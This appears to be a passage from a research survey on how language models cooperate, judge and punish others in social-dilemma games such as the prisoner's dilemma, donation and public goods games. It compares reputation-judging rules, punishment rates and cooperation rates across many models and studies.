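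In separate conversations, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether contributing 2 units every round and reaching the target earned more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. This mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, because a very cautious player might knowingly accept a lower average to avoid losing everything. It does show that a model's evaluation of strategies can differ from how it plays the same game. However, the question was only about payoffs, so the answers don't show which strategy the models would give a higher score.

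People adjust to their situation more than language models do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, human cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% when partners kept changing. Gemma's rate fell from 93% to 88%, and Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. The models cooperated by answering "B", so Qwen's result could also come from a preference for that letter.

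### Training on payoffs

Further training can remove a model's cooperation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make rewarded actions more likely. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it to train copies of open models that played each other, rewarding each player for its own payoff. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the options renamed A and B, every model started out earning more than mutual defection would give, but all of them drifted towards defection during training.

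In the other two games, players divided items they valued differently. Qwen models briefly improved on greedy play, then fell back to it. Llama and Gemma models did poorly from the start, so they had little cooperation to lose. In the version with messages, trained players truthfully revealed the information that determined how much they valued the coins, then proposed to take all of them.

How much the models cooperated depended on the reward used in training. When Piche and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for the two players' total payoff in the game with messages, it learned to cooperate and earned 49.9 points per round with a copy of itself, almost the maximum. Against a greedy player it earned only 17.5, while the greedy player earned 50.6. A third method, Advantage Alignment, favours moves that help the partner when the player's own recent results have been good and moves that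 hurt the partner when they have been bad. It usually produced players that cooperated with each other and withheld cooperation from greedy ones, although two of eight training runs produced greedy players.

The same starting model became a defector, an easily exploited cooperator or a reciprocator, depending on how the researchers trained it. If all three versions then scored the same matches, any difference in their scores would have to come from their training.

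## How language models rate people who help or refuse to help

A model that rarely cooperates as a player may still approve when others cooperate. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues tested 21 language models only as judges. The models read short stories in which one person either helps another or refuses, then gave their opinion of the person who made the choice. The models had nothing to lose if the person helped, and the standard prompt set no objective, so the answers should reflect the models' own leanings. The newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025.

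### From one-word answers to an assessment rule

A typical story has two people, Omar and Olivia. The prompt tells the model that when it last saw Olivia with somebody else, it thought she was bad. Olivia asks Omar for help, and he chooses not to help her. The model must give its opinion of Omar in one word, "good" or "bad".

Pires and colleagues wrote the story in five wordings and nine contexts. In one context the recipient needs money to eat, in another she just wants help with a problem, and one version gives no context. They also used 240 ordered pairs of names. The donor could help or refuse, and the recipient could have a good or a bad reputation, for a total of 5 × 9 × 240 × 2 × 2 = 43,200 prompts.

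A program converts "good" into 1, "bad" into 0 and "neutral" into 0.5, and discards answers it cannot classify. Averaging the scores for each combination of choice and recipient's reputation gives four numbers that describe the model's assessment rule. A model that followed image scoring exactly would average 1 for helping and 0 for refusing, whatever the recipient's reputation. Language models' averages usually fall somewhere between those of the textbook rules.

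Pires and colleagues report averages from which a cooperation premium can be calculated, though they do not calculate it themselves. GPT-4o rated as good 100% of donors who helped a good recipient and 19.7% of those who refused, a premium of 0.80. For bad recipients, the figures were 99.7% and 68.5%, a premium of 0.31. Half the stories have a bad recipient, so the overall premium is the average of the two, 0.56.

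Three models often gave answers that the program could not classify. Llama 2 13B wrote long explanations containing both "good" and "bad". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge somebody on so little information, mostly when the donor had refused to help or when the story did not state the costs. Their average ratings of donors who refused therefore cover only the stories they judged. If they declined mainly when it was unclear whether the donor had done wrong, these averages overstate how harshly they judge such donors.

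### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

The models nearly all agreed when the recipient was good. Nineteen of the 21 gave a good label to essentially every donor who helped, while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B did so 96.1% and 84.7% of the time. When the donor refused to help a good recipient, 20 models gave a good label in at most a quarter of the stories, but Llama 2 7B did so in 84.9%.

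The models disagreed much more when the recipient was bad. Fifteen of them still approved of helping at least 95% of the time, but approval of refusing ranged from 0.7% to 83.5%. The table shows how often six of the models called the donor good, followed by the overall premium.

| Judge | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
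| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1% | 0% | 46.1% | 0.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 19.7% | 99.7% | 68.5% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 2.5% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 82.6% | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 83.5% | 0.16 |

Phi-3.5 Mini's ratings match image scoring almost exactly, while GPT-4o's are closer to simple standing, which excuses a refusal to help someone bad. Gemma 2 27B's ratings fall between image scoring and shunning. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fit none of the four rules, because its rating of someone who deals with a bad recipient hardly depends on whether that person helps or refuses.

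Llama 3.3 70B is the only model close to stern judging, under which helping a bad person is bad. Its premium is 0.98 with good recipients and −0.56 with bad ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro's premium with bad recipients is also negative, but only slightly (−0.08). The other 19 models rate helping above refusing regardless of the recipient's reputation, and all 21 do so when the recipient is good.

In most model families, the newer or larger models judge less by image scoring and more by simple standing, which lowers the premium. The premium fell from 0.83 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o, and from 0.91 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.62 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of each drop comes from excusing refusals to help bad people, but about a quarter to a third comes from greater tolerance of refusals to help good people, which none of the four textbook rules allows. Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of 0.4% of refusals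 to help good people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of 14.5%.

The ratings also depended on the details of the story. Averaged over all models, approval of refusing a bad recipient was almost 40% lower when the story named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when it did neither. Changing the gender or apparent regional origin of the names shifted the averages by up to almost 10%. For example, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused to help a man than towards a man who refused to help a woman. Ratings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small changed little between stories, but those by Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B changed a lot, so a handful of stories would give a poor estimate of the premium for some judges.

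### Cooperation under each model's rule

Pires and colleagues also simulated what would happen if everyone in a population adopted one model's verdicts. 100 simulated people repeatedly meet in pairs, and one of each pair, the donor, can help the other by giving up one fifth of what the other gains. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only people with good reputations. Onlookers update the donor's reputation by the model's rule, with occasional errors, and people tend to copy strategies that earn more. They measured the share of meetings in which the donor helps.

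When everyone shares the same reputations, the share of meetings with cooperation is about 0.96 near stern judging, 0.75 near simple standing, 0.51 near image scoring and 0.24 near shunning. Most of the models lie between image scoring and simple standing, so their verdicts would sustain cooperation in roughly half to three quarters of meetings. Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts would sustain the most cooperation. GPT-4o's would sustain less than their closeness to simple standing suggests, because it sometimes approved of people who refused to help a good recipient.

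The two models with the smallest premiums had opposite effects. Llama 3.3 70B (0.21) produced the most cooperation, and Llama 2 7B (0.16) produced none. Llama 2 7B approves of nearly everyone, so people who never help keep their good reputations and keep receiving help. Llama 3.3 70B's premium is small only because its preference between helping and refusing reverses when the recipient is bad rather than good, and the two preferences partly cancel. A developer who picked judges by their overall premium would reject both models, even though Llama 3.3 70B rewards the behaviour that sustains cooperation in this population.

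That advantage depends on shared reputations. When each person kept a private opinion of everyone else, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's rule but stayed moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so disagreements about the recipient cannot cause disagreements about the donor.

### Asking the judge what it would have done

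In one variation, Pires and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to consider what it would have done in the donor's situation. If models judge as they play, this should make a model that would have helped harsher on people who refuse, and a model that would have refused more lenient.

They tried this sentence and three others on four of the 21 models. In one, they asked the judge to consider that its opinion could affect whether other people help in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. In another, they asked whether the opinion clearly rewarded cooperative behaviour and discouraged uncooperative behaviour. In the last, they asked what would happen to cooperation if everyone formed opinions by the same reasoning. The table shows the premium calculated from each set of answers.

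| Judge | No added sentence | What it would have done | Maximise cooperation | Reward cooperation clearly | If everyone judged this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Asking the judge to imagine itself as the donor lowered the premium for two models, raised it slightly for one and left Gemini 1.5 Pro's unchanged. Phi-4 approved of 84.4% of people who refused a bad recipient, up from 52.9%, but only 0.9% of those who refused a good one, down from 2.9%. One would expect this from a model that would itself help good people and refuse bad ones. Qwen 2.5 7B became slightly harsher on refusals, which might happen if the model would always have helped as the donor.

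Llama 3.1 8B's results are harder to explain this way, because taking the donor's perspective should not make a model condemn both helping and refusing. After the added sentence, it approved of only 42.5% of donors who helped a good recipient, down from 84.7%, and still approved of almost nobody who refused. It also rated fewer of these helpers good with each of the other three sentences, and when asked what would happen if everyone judged this way, it called nearly every donor bad in every situation. The simplest explanation is that extra instructions of almost any kind push this small model towards answering "bad".

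Pires and colleagues also used the models only as observers, so nobody knows whether Phi-4, which came to accept donors' refusals to help bad recipients so readily, would have refused them itself. To find out whether imagining the donor's position links a model's judgments to its own choices, researchers could ask each model what it would do in each story, then ask it to judge a donor who made the same choice or the opposite one.

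Telling the judge to maximise cooperation had a more uniform effect. The premium rose in all four models, and their rules moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed most. Its approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62.0% to 86.9%, and its approval of refusing them fell from 69.9% to 44.3%. A stated goal can therefore make judges with different initial leanings more alike.

The models seem to have treated "maximise cooperation" as an instruction to praise every act of help. In the simulation, this works only moderately well when reputations are shared, since image scoring sustains about half as much cooperation as stern judging. It works much better when opinions are private. The prompt did not describe how reputations spread, so the models could not determine which case applied.

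### Judging moves in a group

Wei and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges of single moves in a three-player public goods game. Each prompt gave the judged player's reputation, the number of other players with good reputations, and the judged player's move. The model then judged whether the move was acceptable. The researchers ran each of the twelve possible cases 50 times.

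The two moves were called X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not sway the answer. The descriptions were less neutral than the names. X meant to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome", and Y meant to do neither. A model could approve of X because its description sounds admirable, without working out who gains and loses in the game. Naming the moves "cooperate" and "defect" gave similar results, as one would expect if the descriptions were already swaying the answer.

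With only the basic information, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, even when the other two players had bad reputations. This is close to image scoring. It differs from the trend that Pires and colleagues found, in which larger and more recent models tended to excuse refusals to help people with bad reputations.

Part of the reason may be that players were in a group. Refusing to help a bad recipient hurts only that person, while contributing nothing to a common pot also hurts any good player in the group. The setting was also more abstract, with "status tags" in place of the model's own earlier opinion of a person. Either difference could lead a judge to go back to considering only the move.

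Wei and colleagues then tested two versions of the prompt with added background. One summarised what the leading eight have in common, which is approving of people who provide for good recipients and accepting it when a good person withholds from a bad one. The other explained that the aim was to find rules that sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding can be acceptable as a sanction. Both versions made the models less approving of contributing alongside bad players and more approving of withholding from them.

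The shift was largest when both of the other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of a good player withholding in fewer than half of the runs, although this case matters most for the 128 stable norms described earlier. Wei and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are too forgiving to protect cooperation against people who never contribute. The models may instead have objected to punishing the innocent third player along with the guilty one, which is a defensible view even if it makes free riding easier.

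The effect of giving judges an added goal depends heavily on its wording. When Pires and colleagues told judges to maximise cooperation, the judges became less tolerant of punitive refusals. Judges became more tolerant of them when Wei and colleagues told them to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and mentioned that sanctions can be acceptable. The models and games also differed, but a developer who wants a judge to reward justified refusals should probably tell it so.

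### Cooperation rates beside judgements

An experiment on people suggests what carry-over from playing to judging could look like. In *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, 2016), online participants played a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each could keep 10 cents or give it up so that their partner received 20. Some participants then learned what their partner had done and rated it from one to five stars.

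Cooperators and defectors gave cooperative partners almost the same average rating, at 4.94 and 4.86 stars. Cooperators gave partners who had defected an average of 1.48 stars, while defectors gave them 2.80. The premium for cooperation was therefore about 3.5 stars among cooperators and 2.1 among defectors, which suggests that defectors also valued cooperation in others, but less than cooperators did.

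Unlike a judge, these raters had a stake in the outcome. A cooperator paired with a defector had just been exploited, whereas a defector paired with another defector had only received the same treatment they gave. Resentment could therefore explain the cooperators' harsher ratings. Still, the result suggests looking for carry-over in how judges rate refusals. In the stories about good recipients, nearly every model approves of nearly every helper, so ratings of help leave little room for carry-over to appear.

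The closest available comparison for language models is between the verdicts that Pires and colleagues collected and the cooperation rates that Affonso measured. Only four models appear under the same name in both studies. The last three rows of the table pair a judge with a different model from the same company.

| Judge | Player | Player's cooperation rate | Judge's premium, good recipients | Judge's premium, bad recipients |
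|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Same model | 8.3% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Same model | 19.9% | 0.98 | −0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Same model | 31.0% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Same model | 36.6% | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 (newer) | 39.8% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini (smaller) | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (newer) | 69.0% | 0.86 | 0.38 |

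Models that rarely cooperate as players still approve of cooperation when they judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash defected in more than 90% of its choices in Affonso's games, yet it approved of every donor who helped a good recipient and 97% of those who helped a bad one. GPT-5 approved of contributing in almost every case that Wei and colleagues gave it, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated as players. A model's low cooperation rate is therefore a poor reason to expect it to favor defectors as a judge.

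The table cannot show whether more cooperative models have larger premiums. Across the four exact matches, the correlation between the cooperation rate and the overall premium is about 0.46, but with only four points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about half the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least cooperative of the four, was also the most lenient towards people who refused to help a good recipient, which weakly resembles the human result. It approved of 25% of them, against 14.2% for DeepSeek V3 and under 3% for the other two. But Llama 3.3 70B, the second least cooperative, approved of only 2.2%.

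The cooperation rates vary too much to support the comparison. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated more than GPT-4o (42.9%) and less than Claude 3.5 (56.8%). Replacing the 8.3% in the table with its rate from that paper would move Gemini 2.0 Flash from the least cooperative of the four exact matches to the most cooperative, with no change in how it judges.

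Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in Affonso's data most closely related to Wei and colleagues' second judge, varies just as much in how often it cooperates. It cooperated 28.5% of the time in Affonso's data. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the strategies it produced under a neutral attitude cooperated fully with one another, but only 8.8% of the time with strategies it produced under an aggressive attitude.

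Pairing different versions is also a problem because play and judgement both change between a company's models. With bad recipients, the premium is 0.82 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.38 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the choice of which one represents a later Claude model can matter more than any effect of play. Five of the 21 judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, played games in Li and Shirado's experiment, so its results could replace two of the mismatched rows with exact matches.

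Even exact matches would compare different tasks. Affonso's players saw payoffs and neutrally labelled options, while Pires and colleagues' judges read about named people who "help" or "not help" each other, usually without any numbers. A model may rate helping favourably in a story because nearly all its training text presents helping as good, yet fail to identify the same choice when it is labelled "option J" and earns three points.

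## Experiments in which the same model both plays and punishes

A few experiments record both how a model plays a social dilemma and how it treats other players who behave well or badly. Because the same model does both, the comparison doesn't require matching model versions across studies. However, punishing differs somewhat from judging, because a model gives up its own points to punish.

*Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014) found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, but that cooperation was not correlated with paying to punish someone who broke a norm. In the experiment by Capraro and colleagues, where rating others was free, cooperators rated defectors more harshly than other defectors did. A weak link between cooperation and paid punishment in language models would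 therefore be only weak evidence that cooperative models don't favor cooperation when scoring is free.

### Ten models in six games

Li and Shirado adapted the games from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand and gave them to ten models, two from each of five developers. One model in each pair answers directly, and the other reasons at length first. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, the pair is a single model with extended thinking switched off or on. Each model played each game 100 times.

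In the prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 points and either keep them or give them all to the partner, who receives double. In the third-party punishment game, participant B takes 50 points from participant C and gains 30. The model, which has 100 points, can give up 6 to remove 30 from B. The model has the same option against its partner in the second-party game, but here it is the victim. In the prompt, the model gave its partner 50 points and the partner gave nothing.

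| Model | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Punishes as victim | Punishes as third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 16% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 79% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% | 74% | 100% |
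| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 0% | 57% | 59% |

All five models that usually cooperated punished B at least 97% of the time. Of the five that rarely cooperated, the two DeepSeek models punished about as often as the cooperators, and the other three punished less often.

The rank correlation between cooperation and third-party punishment is 0.46, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings match. If the two were unrelated, ten models would still give a correlation at least that far from zero nearly one time in five. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. It is 0.23 for the eight models in Li and Shirado's earlier version, which lacked Qwen, and 0.09 if the Claude models are left out as well. Dropping only DeepSeek-R1 from the ten raises it to 0.77. The ten models also form five closely related pairs, and seven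 of the ten punished B at least 95% of the time, which leaves little variation to explain.

Comparing the two models within each pair is more informative because it holds the developer fixed. In the OpenAI, Gemini and Qwen pairs, the reasoning model cooperated far less (by 79, 93 and 100 percentage points) and also punished B less (by 39, 19 and 41 points). In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, cooperation fell by only 3 or 4 points and punishment rose slightly. The rank correlation between the two changes is 0.9. With five pairs, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The DeepSeek pair is doubtful evidence because DeepSeek-V3 cooperated so rarely in the prisoner's dilemma that its rate could hardly fall. In the public goods game, where the rate could fall further, cooperation fell from 23% to zero while punishment rose.

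This pattern suggests that something about reasoning reduces both cooperation and punishment. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models favour individual rationality. Giving and punishing both use up a model's own points, so a model that starts trying to keep its points has the same reason to stop doing either. This shared cause could explain the drop in both behaviours, but it would not affect the scores a model gives as a judge, because a judge has no points to lose.

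Reasoning can also change how much a single model cooperates. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it decided without writing out any steps, but in 33% when it had to write out 15. They did not repeat this experiment with the punishment games. Developers often ask a judge to explain its score, so if a model answers at once as a player and reasons at length as a judge, a difference between the roles could be due to the reasoning.

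### What a punishment rate leaves out

DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and always punished B. One explanation is that it applies a norm of cooperation to others but not to itself. Another is that cooperating requires giving up all 100 of its points, while punishing requires giving up only 6. Each point given up adds two to its partner's total when it cooperates and removes five from B's when it punishes. A model that gives the other players a little weight might therefore punish but not cooperate.

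Punishment also measures only one side of the cooperation premium. Willingness to punish suggests that a model would score bad behaviour low, but it doesn't show how the model would score good behaviour. A judge that gave everybody 2 out of 10 would look like a strict enforcer but have a premium of zero.

To find something like a premium from punishment, researchers would need to know how often a model also punishes people who did nothing wrong, but Li and Shirado's third-party game has no version in which B leaves C alone. That comparison matters because "Option A" was the cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, and the choice to punish in the two games where models could remove points. A model that preferred the first option would appear both cooperative and punitive, which would raise the correlation. Such a preference can't explain all the results, since DeepSeek-V3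 chose Option A 3% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 95% of the time in the third-party game.

B also does something different from defecting, because B takes C's points, whereas a defector only declines to give. The second-party game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma in this respect, and there GPT-4o punished only 13% of the time, compared with 98% in the third-party game. GPT-4o may punish taking more readily than withholding, or it may punish more readily on someone else's behalf than on its own. Either way, the 98% rate doesn't reliably predict how it would score a defector.

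Pires and colleagues also asked five of the ten models, matched by name, to judge stories about helping, with no payoff at stake. Those judgements can be compared with how the models play and how they punish when punishing lowers their own payoff.

| Model | Cooperates | Punishes as third party | Premium, good recipients | Premium, bad recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.15 |
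| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 95% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 98% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 97% | 0.86 | 0.38 |

The two models that almost never cooperated had an average premium of 0.67 across all the stories, compared with 0.56 for the three that almost always cooperated. Carry-over would predict the opposite, though the difference is small and both uncooperative models come from one developer. The earlier comparison, which used Affonso's cooperation rates, gave a positive correlation, but in Affonso's data Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only 8.3% of the time.

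### Changing the price of punishment

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) varied how many points a participant must give up to punish someone. One participant divides 30 points with another. An onlooker with 10 points can accept the division or give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving personas to GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

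All four models punished more often than people did. People punished less as the price of punishing rose and more as the division became more unequal. The models generally responded less to the price than people did, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was expensive. The models' punishment jumped when the division changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high and fairly flat up to 20:10.

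Some of the divisions in this experiment were fair, which provides the comparison missing from Li and Shirado's third-party game. The jump in punishment between 15:15 and 16:14 shows that the models were responding to unfairness, not simply preferring to punish. The models' weak response to the price of punishing also makes it more plausible that the two DeepSeek models, which appear in both experiments, punish because they disapprove.

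It is less helpful for explaining why o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen3-30B with extended thinking punished least in Li and Shirado's experiment. All three are reasoning models, and Liu and colleagues tested none of them. However, the two reasoning models they did test, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than their other two models. The cost of punishing could therefore still account for much of the low punishment by o1 and the others.

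All-or-nothing punishment would be a problem in a judge whose scores train another agent. If the judge marks down a 16:14 division as heavily as 20:10, an agent that moves from 20:10 to 16:14 gets no credit for the improvement. The threshold may come partly from the options the models had, since a punisher could only accept a division or wipe out the divider's earnings. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 10 might make finer distinctions.

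Liu and colleagues also had participants rate how pleasant or unpleasant their reaction to the division was, from −100 to 100, before deciding whether to punish. The rating cost nothing, so it is close to an unpaid verdict. Whatever it means for a language model, it can be compared with whether the model then paid to punish. The two agreed more closely in three of the four models than in people. For unfair divisions, controlling for the price of punishing, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

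Part of that agreement may come from asking participants to rate their reaction before they decide. In a second experiment, participants who made the decision without giving a rating punished less. The difference was larger for GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than for people, and about the same for o3-mini. A model that has just written down a strongly negative reaction may punish because that is consistent with what it wrote. If so, the link would be weaker if the rating and the decision were collected in separate conversations. The participants also did not play a cooperation game, so the data can connect a model's evaluations to its punishment but not to its cooperation.

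### Models that prefer to reward

A judge can encourage cooperation by scoring cooperators high or defectors low. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models both reward and punish each other in a public goods game that economists designed for people. Seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first joins one of two groups, only one of which allows rewards and punishments. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put in its group's pot, which grows 1.6-fold before the members share it equally.

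Members of the group with sanctions receive 20 more tokens, which they can keep or spend on each other. Each token spent to reward another member gives that member one token, and each token spent to punish removes three. The prompts do not include a goal. The table shows punishments per 100 rewards, converted from the reported ratios.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per 100 rewards |
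|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 60 |
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | 166 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse. Models that contributed more also tended to lean further towards rewards (the rank correlation between contributions and the ratio of punishments to rewards is −0.38). That could easily be chance, since there are only nine entries and three are the same model at different reasoning settings. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run.

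The correlation could mean that cooperative models prefer to encourage cooperation by rewarding it, but it could also arise because the models played with copies of themselves, so a generous model met generous partners and had less to punish. Llama 3.3 70B contributed at least 15 tokens in 92% of its decisions and never gave 5 tokens or fewer, which the researchers counted as free riding. The ratio also does not show who received the rewards. A model that spread its rewards evenly would have the same ratio as one that gave them all to the highest contributors, but only the second would give others a reason to contribute.

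The rules also favour rewards because punishment shrinks the group's total payoff. A punishment costs one token and destroys three, so the group loses four, while a reward only moves one token from one player to another. A model that gives weight to the group's total payoff would therefore be less likely to punish free riders unless it predicted that punishment would make them contribute more later. As a judge, the same model could give free riders a low score without destroying any tokens.

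How often a model punishes can depend as much on its available options as on which model it is. GPT-4o punished 98% of the time when it could only punish B or do nothing, but its ratio of punishments to rewards here rounds to zero. DeepSeek-V3 punished 95% of the time with the earlier options, but only once for every 20 rewards here. The offences also differed, since few players in these groups did anything as bad as taking another's points. Still, a developer would draw opposite conclusions from the two results about how harsh either model would be as a judge.

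Llama 3.3 70B also judged differently when judging involved spending tokens. When it judged the stories used by Pires and colleagues, it disapproved of most people who helped someone with a bad reputation. Here, it mostly rewarded its partners. A model that labels people strictly can evidently still be lenient when it spends tokens on them, at least when nearly all its partners are contributing.

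Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the reasons models gave for their decisions. Models whose groups became more cooperative over time cited cooperation 63 percentage points more often than models whose groups collapsed, and mentioned influencing the other players, for example through sanctions, 38 points more often. This is some evidence that models that give reasons for cooperating also tend to give reasons for enforcing cooperation, although they gave both while they had tokens at stake.

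### Punishing the highest contributors

A model may punish often and still discourage cooperation if it punishes the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in a four-player public goods game with ten rounds and 20 tokens per round. In one version, players see what the others contributed and can then assign each of them up to 10 punishment points. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target.

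Teo measured how the punishment a player received changed with that player's contribution. A positive slope means higher contributors received more punishment, and a negative slope means lower contributors did. The table lists this slope alongside each model's contribution in the last round of the version without punishment.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last contribution (of 20) | Punishment per extra token contributed |
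|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | −0.25 |

The largest model contributed least and was the only one that clearly punished low contributors more than high contributors. The three models that contributed most punished high contributors more. Across the six model sizes, the rank correlation between a model's contribution and the slope of its punishment on the target's contribution is 0.89, so models that cooperated more tended to punish cooperation more. As a measure of how well cooperation in play carries over to judging, this would be strongly negative.

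Teo treats the slopes as a secondary result that needs replication, because they change direction between model sizes and shift with the wording of the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model's slope was −0.54 in the first round but positive on average over all rounds. The program that read the replies also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not find a number, so the recorded amounts are too low.

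People who punish high contributors are often free riders retaliating against the cooperators who probably fined them. Teo found almost no sign of this in the models. The correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. The smaller models may not have been enforcing any norm. The prompt lists each player's contribution and then asks for a number beside each player, so a weak model might simply write larger numbers next to larger contributions.

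Punishment did not support cooperation in these groups. Last-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower when punishment was available, whereas in the human experiments they were about 12 tokens higher. Using a model's punishments to estimate how it would judge requires knowing whom it punished as well as how often. A small model might respond to large contributions with large numbers whatever the task. It would then give cooperators high scores when asked to rate players and heavy fines when asked to punish them, without favouring cooperation in either case.

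### Assessing a partner after the game

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models play a donation game and then publish an assessment of their partner, which is close to unpaid judging. Nine agents running on the same model play in pairs, and no pair meets twice. The donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gets 5. The recipient then writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or criticism. The recipient gives up no units to send it. The agents swap roles in their next round, so each one both plays and assesses.

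The experiment covered four chat models and four reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3.1 was in both groups because its thinking mode can be switched on or off. When agents could not send messages and the prompt described the game as endless, the reasoning models never cooperated. Two chat models cooperated, GPT-4o Mini 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. When agents could send messages, cooperation rose to an average of 85% among the reasoning models and 87% among the chat models.

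Most models praised donors who cooperated, but they differed more in how they treated defectors. The reasoning models, which never cooperated when nobody could report on them, mostly criticised defectors, while the chat models mostly described them in neutral terms. The two groups differed in this way even though they cooperated about equally once messages were possible. In a second game, where both partners chose at the same time, the difference in criticism nearly disappeared, with 42.6% of the reasoning models' messages about defectors being negative, against 38.2% of the chat models'.

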